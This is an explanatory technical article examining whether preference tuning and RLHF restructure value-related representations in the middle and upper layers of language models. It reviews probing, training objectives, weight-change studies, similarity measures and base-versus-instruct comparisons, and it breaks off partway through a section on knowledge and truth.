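# How preference tuning and RLHF change value-related representations in the middle and upper layers of language models

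## What preference tuning is and what would count as restructured values

A large language model starts out as a base model, a neural network trained on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) to predict the next token. Developers turn base models into chat assistants through further training, called post-training. One part of post-training, preference tuning, uses people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT. Because this step trains on human approval, it is a natural place to look for the source of an assistant's apparent values. Some researchers have compared base models with the assistants built from them, found differences, and concluded that alignment training reshaped how the models represent values. How far that conclusion holds depends on what the tuning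 consists of and what such comparisons can measure.

### From base model to assistant

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a calendar note about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the Llama 3.1 base, names Bush, gives the dates of both his terms and stops. Both models produce the correct name, but only Tülu answers as if the prompt were a question. Developers call a released assistant like Tülu an instruct model.

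*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts, and then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to reproduce such answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same next-token objective as the original training but different text. In current models it also introduces the chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model has ordinarily been trained only with markers for the start and end of a text. An experimenter who gives the template to the instruct model and plain text to the base model therefore changes the input as well as the model.

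The contractors then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model with an added output layer that returns a single score for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. Finally, the assistant answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) changed the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the assistant close to its SFT version.

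*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that pursues the same objective in fewer steps. DPO takes pairs of preferred and rejected answers and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. It does not train a separate reward model or generate answers during training. The term preference optimisation covers both methods.

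Neither route collects statements of values. The comparisons record which answer a labeller preferred, for whatever reason. Of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% were requests for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were requests for ideas. None of the ten listed categories is for moral or political questions. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured "human values" in any broader sense. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, but rejects the view that post-training as a whole is superficial.

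Post-training also involves more stages than it used to. Tülu 3 was trained with supervised tuning on about a million examples, then preference tuning on about a million pairs, then a small round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers, as in mathematics, without using human preferences. DeepSeek R1 was trained in four stages and, in Lambert's summary, used preference reward models only in the last. By 2026 several laboratories were training specialist models and distilling them into one. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used more than ten. The difference between a released instruct model and its base therefore reflects all these stages, and preference tuning may account for a small part of it.

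### Reading values off activations

A language model processes text in layers, from a dozen in small models to 126 in Llama 3.1 405B (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, since all layers communicate through it but it does no processing itself. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. The "middle and upper layers" run from roughly 40% of the model's depth to the output, or from about layer 13 in a 32-layer model. They are a reasonable place to look for value-related representations because early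 layers mostly handle simple patterns such as position, and deeper ones handle meaning.

Write h(x) for the residual-stream vector at some chosen layer when the model reads text x, usually taken at the last token. Suppose a researcher has one pile of texts that describe good conduct and another that describe bad conduct. There are two common ways to find out whether h(x) tells them apart. A linear probe is a small classifier that the researcher trains on the vectors while the language model itself stays frozen:

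p(good | x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe classifies new texts well, the two piles are linearly separable at that layer. The alternative needs no training at all. The researcher averages the vectors of each pile and subtracts:

v = mean of h(x) over good texts − mean of h(x) over bad texts

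*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses difference-in-means directions for the "moral foundations", a list from psychology that includes care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and found that separability rose steadily with depth in their networks, although training required it only of the last layer. Higher separability in the upper layers is therefore not evidence that anything special has happened there. Probes can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments in which probes could decode activations from randomly initialised networks, and others in which a flexible probe memorised its training labels. One remedy is to train the same probe on shuffled labels as well and report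 the gap between the two accuracies, known as selectivity.

The deeper difficulty is that a vector can contain information that the rest of the system doesn't use. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's signals, even though the retina does not recognise objects.

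### The claim and four tests of it

The claim at issue is that preference training reorganises value-relevant representations in the middle and upper layers, and that the measured gap between base and instruct models is evidence of this. To count as reorganised, the information must be arranged or used differently, not just moved.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruct version and concluded that preference alignment is concentrated in the middle of the network, mainly in layer 8 of 16. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measures how far a model's "value vectors" move between its base and instruct versions. The shift is 0.180 for Llama 2 7B and 6.032 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the paper interprets the increase as a sign that later alignment procedures constrain values more strongly.

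Getting from such numbers to the claim takes four steps, and each can fail while the others hold.

Tuning almost always changes the activations a model produces on the same input. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues against seeing tuning as a thin filter over an untouched core, because SFT and RLHF update the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge. Some difference is therefore expected, and finding one is weak evidence for anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Small differences from many layers can therefore accumulate, so we should expect a gap that widens with depth from almost any tuning, including tuning on recipes or tax law.

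To count as restructured values, a difference must concern values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable distinction for prompts: a prompt is value-laden if it calls for a normative judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and factual if it asks for the current immigration rate. The distinction is harder to apply inside a model, because moral texts also differ from others in tone, topic, length and vocabulary. A real change inside a model can also be unrelated to values. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports "substantial restructuring" between the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, in the matrix that turns the final vector into words. Components that stood for brackets and symbols in the base model stood for Turkish, Korean and English words in the instruct model, but the components with ethically troubling vocabulary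 were present in both versions at similar strength.

Two papers use better controls. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), which derives moral directions from a model's reading of a history of past deeds, checks that a pleasant but morally irrelevant history has less effect than a morally good one. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) goes further and tries to separate moral subject matter, the act of judging, and cue words such as "morally" across 14 models. Without controls like these, a comparison of base and instruct models may be measuring politeness.

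To test whether preference tuning caused a difference, a study should compare checkpoints from just before and just after the preference stage, or train two copies that differ only in that stage. Comparing a base model with a released assistant can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because every stage of post-training lies between them. Chaudhury's paper describes the instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), yet labels its activations "DPO" in a figure and draws its conclusion about preference tuning. The paper on Qwen's punctuation attributes the difference to "Qwen's RLHF procedure" after comparing only the first and last models. In the Llama figures from *Do LLMs Have Values?*, the base model changes between generations along with the tuning, so it could also explain the differences. Separating the stages matters because Bhatia and colleagues, who followed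 Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training, found that SFT mostly set the stances the models expressed and that standard preference optimisation seldom changed them. Their evidence is about answers, though, so it doesn't show whether preference optimisation changed the activations.

*Use* means that the model's behaviour depends on the changed representation. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model causally uses it. To test use, a researcher has to intervene on the running model by adding a direction to the activations (steering), deleting it (ablation) or transplanting activations from one model into another (patching). These interventions need controls, since pushing a network in any direction disturbs it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports that deleting the direction for one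 moral foundation in OLMo-2 7B harms the model's continuations on that foundation more than on the others, but calls the result preliminary because the experiment included no random directions for comparison.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show why the tests need different measurements. Suppose that at some layer of the base model, "good" texts have an average activation of (1, 0) and "bad" texts have an average of (−1, 0). Individual texts scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The difference-in-means direction is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0). We can measure separability as the distance between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which is 2 / 0.5 = 4. At that value, the best linear rule sorts 97.7% of texts correctly.

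The later layers have to read this vector to act on it. Suppose they multiply it by reading weights (1, 0), which picks out the first coordinate. "Good" texts then score +1 and "bad" texts −1, and the model's output expresses approval of any text that scores above zero.

Here are four possible tuned versions of the model. In model A, both averages move up by 3. In B, they move farther apart along the same line. In C, they rotate by 90 degrees. In D, the activations don't change, but tuning changes the later layers' reading weights from (1, 0) to (−1, 0).

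| Model | "Good" average | "Bad" average | Distance each average moves | Cosine with base direction | Separability | Scores, good / bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | – | – | 4 | +1 / −1 |
| A | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1 | 4 | +1 / −1 |
| B | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 8 | +2 / −2 |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 1.41 | 0 | 4 | 0 / 0 |
| D | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1 / +1 |

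Activation distance is by far the largest in A, even though the contrast between good and bad has not changed there. Every text has moved by the same amount, as it might if the second coordinate represented "this is a conversation". The four distances differ only because the shift in A happens to be 3. A shift of 1 would give A the same distance as B, and a shift of 1.41 would give it the same distance as C. Because activation distance measures only how far the activations moved, it cannot be used to identify the kind of movement.

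The cosine is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. It distinguishes C from the other cases but does not distinguish A, B and D from one another. It has to be computed between the directions from bad to good. A researcher who instead compares the raw averages for "good" texts in A, (1, 0) and (1, 3), gets 0.32 and may report a drastic reorientation, although the direction from bad to good has not changed.

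Separability detects the change in B but not in the other cases. If tuning doubles the scatter along with the averages, separability stays at 4 and B is only a change of units. Even if the scatter stays the same, the best rule's accuracy rises only from 97.7% to 99.997%, a difference few experiments could detect. In C, a newly trained probe scores 97.7%, as in the base model, but the base model's own probe, applied unchanged, does no better than chance.

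Together, the three measures distinguish A, B and C, but they cannot distinguish D, the one whose approval has reversed, from an untuned model. Something like D is quite possible in a real network. *Talking Heads* traces how layers of a language model write features into small subspaces of the residual stream for later layers to read, and training can change the layers that read as well as those that write. But as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, if two models give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final output layer accounts for the whole difference. Measuring every layer would therefore usually detect D somewhere above the point where the reading changed, and might then attribute the change to the wrong layer.

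C is ambiguous in a different way, because the same activations could occur whether the model has lost the distinction between good and bad or its behaviour hasn't changed at all. The table assumes that the later layers still read the first coordinate, which no longer carries the distinction. But Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no preferred axes, so rotating it along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If tuning also turned the reading weights to (0, 1), the scores in C would be +1 and −1 again.

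Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. The same input-output function allows almost any arrangement of the hidden activations, including one that forms the outline of an elephant. Similar activations can also serve different functions. However, networks that must withstand random changes to their weights have to use arrangements that reflect the task. A tuned model and its base model are also a less extreme case than two unrelated solutions, because tuning starts from the base model's weights. A wholesale rotation therefore looks less likely than a shift or a stretch, but this is a guess about typical tuning that only measurement can confirm for a given model.

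Researchers often replace these simple measures with a single score for how similar two whole sets of activations are. Klabunde and colleagues classify such scores by the transformations they ignore. A score that ignores translations rates A as identical to the base model, one that ignores rotations rates C as identical, and one that ignores uniform scaling rates B as identical if the scatter has grown in proportion. A researcher who chooses a score therefore decides in advance which of these changes count as restructuring. No score computed from this layer alone can detect D. To detect it, a researcher would have to push the activations towards "good" in both models and see approval rise in the base model and fall in the tuned one.

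## What the training objective and the weight changes imply

The objective that RLHF and DPO share refers only to the probabilities of answers, so we can infer little about the inside of a tuned model from the training method alone. Measurements of the weights narrow the possibilities, but they are better evidence of how much a model changed than of what the change means.

### The objective and its optimum

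Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) for the same probability in the frozen starting model, usually the SFT version. With r(x, y) for the reward, Rafailov and colleagues start from the aim of maximising

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over prompts and over answers that the model itself generates. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over those answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the price of diverging. The best possible model has an exact form:

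π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the starting model gives each with 50% probability. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and β is 0.5. The factor for A is e^(1/0.5) = e² ≈ 7.4 and the factor for B is 1, so the odds move from 1:1 to 7.4:1 and A's probability rises to about 88%. Always answering A would increase the expected reward but also the divergence penalty. The objective is 0.5 when A's probability is 50%, 0.72 at 88% and 0.65 at 100%.

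The optimum depends heavily on the starting model. If that model gave A only 1% of the time, the same reward would raise A to about 7%, and an answer that started with zero probability would stay at zero. The optimum reweights answers the starting model could already give, although real training only approximates it.

DPO reaches the same optimum by turning the formula around. It treats the model's own change in log-probability as a reward:

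r̂(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

For each pair of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO then moves the weights in proportion to

β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of how strongly each weight in the network affects the quantity after it. The bracket raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ term scales these changes. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, because r̂ is zero before training, and falls to 0.12 once r̂ is 2 higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

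In the example, a reward difference of 1 means that people choose A over B in σ(1), or 73%, of comparisons. DPO settles when the 73% of pairs that push towards A, each with strength 0.27, balance the 27% that push towards B, each with strength 0.73. This happens when A leads by 1 in r̂, which at β = 0.5 again gives odds of e² and a probability of 88%. The model favours A more heavily than people did, by an amount that depends on β, which the developer chooses. How strongly a tuned model's answers favour one option therefore does not directly measure how strongly the labellers favoured it.

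Neither formula contains a term for layers, activations or values. The gradient reaches weights throughout the network, but only through their effect on the answer. A model could come to favour A through a new output matrix, a stronger direction in layer 20 or small adjustments everywhere, and the score would be the same if the answer probabilities were the same. Where the preferred and rejected answers barely differ in the values they express, the gradient carries little information about values.

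Wang (2026) demonstrates this freedom in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* by shuffling the 8,960 internal neurons in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and rearranging their incoming and outgoing weights to match. The layer's outputs stayed the same up to rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the instruct model fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. The near-perfect match before the shuffle indicates that tuning had left the neurons in place.

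### Why late layers can look most changed

Because changes accumulate in the residual stream, the gap between the original and tuned models' activations tends to widen with depth. It widens faster when the layers' changes point in the same direction. Suppose tuning makes each layer of a 32-layer model add an extra vector of length 0.1. If these vectors all point the same way, the total shift after the last layer is 32 × 0.1 = 3.2. If they are at right angles to one another, Pythagoras' theorem gives √32 × 0.1, or about 0.57. After layer 8, the totals are 0.8 and about 0.28. A plot of activation distance would therefore climb between layers 8 and 32 by a factor of four in the first case and two in the second, even though tuning had changed every layer by the same amount.

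Layer 20 will produce a different output if the layers below it have changed, even if its own weights have not. It may amplify the difference or cancel part of it. In the pairs Wang studied, perturbations grew at most linearly through the interior of the network.

To find which layer tuning changed, a researcher can feed the same vector into a given layer of both models, such as layer 20, and compare what each version adds. Dividing the distance between the two models' activations by the length of the residual stream vector takes less computation, but it measures the relative size of the difference at that depth, not which layer produced it. If that length also grows with depth, the relative change may stay flat or even fall while the raw distance rises.

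### How far the weights move

Wang compared the weights of eight base models with those of their instruct versions. The models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. Post-training changed nearly every tensor (a separate matrix or list of weights). In Llama-3.1-8B all 291 tensors changed, and in Qwen2.5-7B only two small ones out of 339 stayed the same.

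The changes were small. Averaged over each layer, the cosine between old and new weights stayed above 0.99 in all eight pairs. Wang also measured relative distance, the length of the change divided by the length of the original weights. Wang reports in the abstract that it was below 0.13, but this holds for only seven pairs. It averaged 0.006 in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 0.110 in Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.156 in the eighth pair, Llama-3.2-1B. A cosine of 0.99 is also a fairly loose bound, since a change at right angles to the original weights can reach 14% of their length before the cosine falls below it.

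Wang notes that Mistral's post-training was mostly SFT and that the Llama 3.2 models had heavier RLHF, which would fit with RLHF moving weights further. But the models also differ in size, architecture and data, and Wang warns against trying to separate these causes using only eight cases. Further training on code and mathematics produced much larger changes, leaving the Coder and Math versions of Qwen2.5 with cosines of only 0.53 to 0.75 with their base models. These changes aren't evidence that learning to program reorganised the models' values, so weight distance alone can't support that claim about chat models either.

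Wang also tested whether the altered layers were still interchangeable with their base versions, by replacing one layer of an instruct model at a time with blends of the two and measuring how well the model predicted Wikipedia text. In four base-instruct pairs, the swap made almost no difference at any layer. The interior layers of Llama-3.2-1B were interchangeable too, but blending the last of its 16 layers raised the prediction error by up to 2.76 nats. At that maximum, the correct next token typically received about a sixteenth of its former probability.

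This is the model in which Chaudhury located preference alignment mainly at layer 8. The two results are compatible, because a layer could matter for preferences but not for encyclopaedia text. But they show how much a model's "most important layer" can depend on the method.

### Sparse updates and rounding

Wang's pairs include every stage of post-training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the preference stage by comparing checkpoints from just before and just after it. Across ten models and seven algorithms, including PPO and DPO, only about 5% to 30% of the weights changed. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in the 70B version. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the models examined.

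The changed weights were spread almost evenly across the layers. After a second DPO run that updated only those weights, 94% of the final weights matched those from the full run. Preference learning seemed to work through a small subnetwork spanning the whole model.

Later work traced much of this pattern to rounding. Models usually compute with weights in bfloat16, a compact number format. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain that bfloat16 can't register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. A typical reinforcement learning step moves the weight by about 0.000003, so the rounded value changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

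In their experiments, which used mathematics problems with checkable answers, about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the rounded values did not change. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also describes a nearly dense underlying update that becomes sparse after rounding. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically.

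Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also objected to how Mukherjee's team counted unchanged weights. The team treated any difference up to 0.00001 as no change, but a weight near 0.001 can move by a full bfloat16 step and stay under that limit. Using a test equivalent to exact equality, Zhu and colleagues found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The gap between the two kinds of training is therefore real, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning changes only a special set of weights. Rounding still matters in practice because a model that runs in bfloat16 computes its activations from the rounded weights.

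The gap may not have much to do with preferences either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO without earlier SFT on similar data left only about 7% of weights unchanged, while SFT on the model's own answers left about 90% unchanged. They argue that training on text to which the model already assigns high probability requires little change to the weights, whatever the algorithm.

The structure of the pretrained weights seems to partly determine which weights change during training, so the most altered weights are a poor guide to where a model represents values. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, mostly for mathematics and code. In the 13th layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, against roughly 0.43 expected by chance. In a separate experiment,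 they rotated or reordered the weights of two layers without changing what the layers computed, and the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

### A few strong directions

The direction of the changes may be more informative than their number. A weight update is a matrix, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the DPO updates to Tülu 3 8B averaged 99.8% of the maximum rank, which suggests that the change is spread over nearly every direction.

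The rank of a weight update counts a barely used direction as much as a dominant one. If one direction has strength 10 and 99 others have strength 1, the rank is 100. Stable rank, which divides the sum of the squared strengths by the largest square, is only 199/100, or about 2. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the two measures. By a simple count, an SFT update to a Qwen model had 97% of full rank, close to the 99.6% for random noise. But the stable rank of updates from SFT, DPO, and training on Wikipedia text or code was 78% to 94% below that of noise. *GeoRA* (2026) likewise found that the update from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards was highly compressible. Updates therefore concentrate in a few directions whether or not the training involves preferences.

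In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested what the strong directions do. They used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix, here with at most 64 directions. Across 12 combinations of model, algorithm and data, training produced a few dominant directions and kept a long tail of weaker ones. They then ran DPO twice on synthetic tasks with checkable answers, once favouring short, direct solutions and once favouring step-by-step work. Afterwards they loaded either the 16 strongest directions (the head) or the remaining ones (the tail) into the untouched base model.

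| DPO run and test | Base | Full update | Head only | Tail only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, familiar tasks | 16.1% | 22.6% | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| Direct, unfamiliar tasks | 8.6% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Step-by-step, familiar tasks | 16.1% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 15.9% |
| Step-by-step, unfamiliar tasks | 8.6% | 1.3% | 17.5% | 8.3% |

The tail alone barely changes the scores, while the head alone changes them a lot, often for the worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head has the dominant effect on behaviour, and mixed updates did behave most like the run that supplied the head. But the head and tail clearly interact, because the full update in the first row scores 22.6%, whereas adding their separate effects would give 0.3%. A component that does nothing by itself can be essential in combination, and the same could be true of a direction in activation space. The experiment shows that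 behaviour depends on how a preference update is organised, but with tasks like these it can't show that the organisation has anything to do with values.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. Their main evidence was that tuning on 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a strong instruction follower. If the hypothesis is right, there is little reason to expect tuning to reorganise a model's values, since it would mostly select a style of response.

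*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain when only its final output matrix changes. Changing that matrix was enough to match aligned models on safety and the removal of toxic language, but not on school mathematics or TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

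Given the same text, a model with only a new output matrix has exactly the same residual stream as its base model. The safety result therefore shows that a model can give safer answers without any change in its middle or upper layers. Ordinary tuning can alter every layer, however, and may produce the same behaviour in a different way.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) defined "superficial" in terms of the length of the shortest computer program that could reach a given score with access to a model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. The pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school mathematics without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%.

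Lambert and others had objected that performance often keeps improving with much more post-training data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the definition should include the required score, because the best result may need far more information than a good one. For the pretrained Olmo 3 7B, reaching their best mathematics score took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits improved the score little further, though the post-training data had included examples from the same benchmark. They also reject Chen's restriction to the output matrix, which in their tests gave neither short programs nor high scores.

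This is good evidence that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs for tasks like those tested (mathematics, translation and instruction following). It has less bearing on representations, because a small amount of information can change them a lot. For example, a prompt of a few hundred bytes changes no weights, but it can alter the activations at every token that follows.

### How a small weight change can have a large effect

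A small change to the weights can also have a large effect on the outputs for some inputs. A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix that preserves the length of every vector it multiplies has a length of √1000, or 31.6, by the measure Wang used, so a 1% change has a length of 0.316. If the change is spread evenly over all directions, every output moves by 1% of its length. If it is concentrated in a single input direction, the output for an input along that direction moves by 32%, and the outputs for inputs at right angles to it stay the same. Real updates have low stable rank, so they probably fall between these extremes. Tuning could therefore greatly change how a model responds to one kind of request, such as a request for help with a crime, while hardly changing its weights or most of its activations.

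Small effects also add up over the length of an answer. If answers A and B are each 100 tokens long, tuning can move the odds from 1:1 to e²:1 by shifting the difference between their total log-probabilities by 2, an average of only 0.02 per token. Someone checking the model's probabilities one token at a time might not notice the change, although the model now gives A rather than B 88% of the time. When a model always picks the most likely token, an even smaller change can reverse a close choice between "Yes" and "No", and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

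The size of an internal change only weakly predicts the size of its effects. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this in a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones and recorded how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between its outputs on the digit task before and after this training explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%, and two measures of activation change explained 52% and 55%.

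## Base and instruct models compared: depth, truth and refusal

Many developers release both a base model and its instruct version, so anyone can give both models the same text and compare their activations. Researchers who have done so disagree about which layers differ most, largely because they used different prompts and similarity measures. Comparisons of particular directions in activation space have given clearer results. In the pairs studied so far, the direction that separates true statements from false ones hardly changes, while the direction linked to refusing harmful requests usually changes a great deal.

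### Where the activations differ

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared which texts have similar activations in Gemma-2-9B and in its instruct version. They ran both models on the same texts, took each layer's activation at the last token of each text, and found the ten other texts with the most similar activations. They measured agreement between two layers as the average fraction of these ten neighbours that the layers shared. On web text, corresponding layers agreed well at every depth. On prompts designed to test instruction following, agreement was much lower in the later layers.

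The weights were the same in both tests, so the late-layer gap depends on the prompt as well as on the pair of models, plausibly because a base model continues an instruction as text while an instruct model answers it. Upper-layer activations at the last token largely determine the next word, so this difference alone would make them differ.

An older study, *Layer by Layer* (Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, 2024), found the main change lower down, in layers 10 to 15 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B. The researchers tuned one copy of the model on more than 60 language tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and a separate specialist copy on each task. They did not use RLHF or a released pair of base and instruct models. They then measured how closely the base model and the multi-task model resembled each specialist. In layers 10 to 15 the multi-task model came to resemble all the specialists closely,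 and it largely kept that resemblance up to the output.

"Middle" in this study refers to where task information appears, which is not necessarily where tuned activations differ most from base activations. The specialists are tuned versions of the base model, so the experiment also compares tuned with base activations. The specialists' similarity to the base model generally fell with depth, which agrees with the late-layer result. On seven tasks left out of the training, the team could not identify a transition in the middle layers.

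*Layer by Layer* and several later papers measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, the researcher makes a table of how similar every pair of texts is at a given layer, centres it by subtracting row and column averages, and calculates how well the two tables match:

CKA = tr(K L) / √(tr(K K) · tr(L L))

K and L are the two centred tables, and tr(K L) is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Uniform shifts, rotations and uniform scaling don't change the CKA score, so models A and C in the earlier two-dimensional example would each score 1 against the base model.

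Directions with high variance also dominate the CKA score. Suppose activations vary along two independent directions, one for format and one for moral content, and the format direction has ten times the variance. If tuning preserves the format direction and replaces the moral one with something unrelated, CKA is still 100/101, or 0.99. A high score is therefore good evidence that the broad arrangement of the activations survived, but it provides little evidence about a direction that accounts for a small part of the variance.

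Raw CKA scores also need a baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared different models with one another and found an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models but 0.864 for untrained ones with random weights. The scores varied with the choice of problems too. Among four base models, CKA was 0.962 on problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on problems that all of them solved.

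Newer measurements support the late-layer pattern, but for reasons that have little to do with values. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models before and after fine-tuning on tasks that included machine translation. In every model and task, CKA changed most in about the last 10% of the model's depth. Even tuning for translation therefore produces a late-layer gap.

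Some training hardly changes CKA at any depth. In *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science left CKA above 0.998 in the three models examined, on three kinds of input. The preceding stage, mid-training, used about 27 billion tokens of selected text and changed over 90% of the weights, and its effect on CKA varied by model. We therefore have no reason to expect all tuning to share one depth profile.

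The authorship of the text that the models read also complicates the comparison. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-70B represents its uncertainty about the next token and its surprise at the last one. The study grouped activations by ranges of each quantity and averaged each group. In all 80 layers, the averages for the base model reading web text varied along directions nearly perpendicular to those for the instruct model reading its own replies.

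They then kept the instruct model and the chat format fixed and replaced its replies with those of a small Qwen model. The directions for its own replies and for Qwen's were nearly as far apart as before. Much of the apparent difference between base and instruct models therefore came from how one model processes its own text compared with text from another source. Steering towards the averages for next-token uncertainty barely changed the output's actual uncertainty, so even a large difference in activations had little effect on behaviour here.

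### Knowledge and truth

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked beyond overall similarity and tested whether particular representations still worked after tuning. They mainly compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with their instruct versions and with versions that had received only SFT, on data from the Tülu project. They also used Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B to study refusal, and Llama-2-7B to study confidence.

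To find where a model stores facts, the researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its activations. They then ran it on a false counterpart, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the recorded one. If the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE, that location carried information the model used. They repeated this for every token and layer and averaged the results over many pairs of statements to map these locations.

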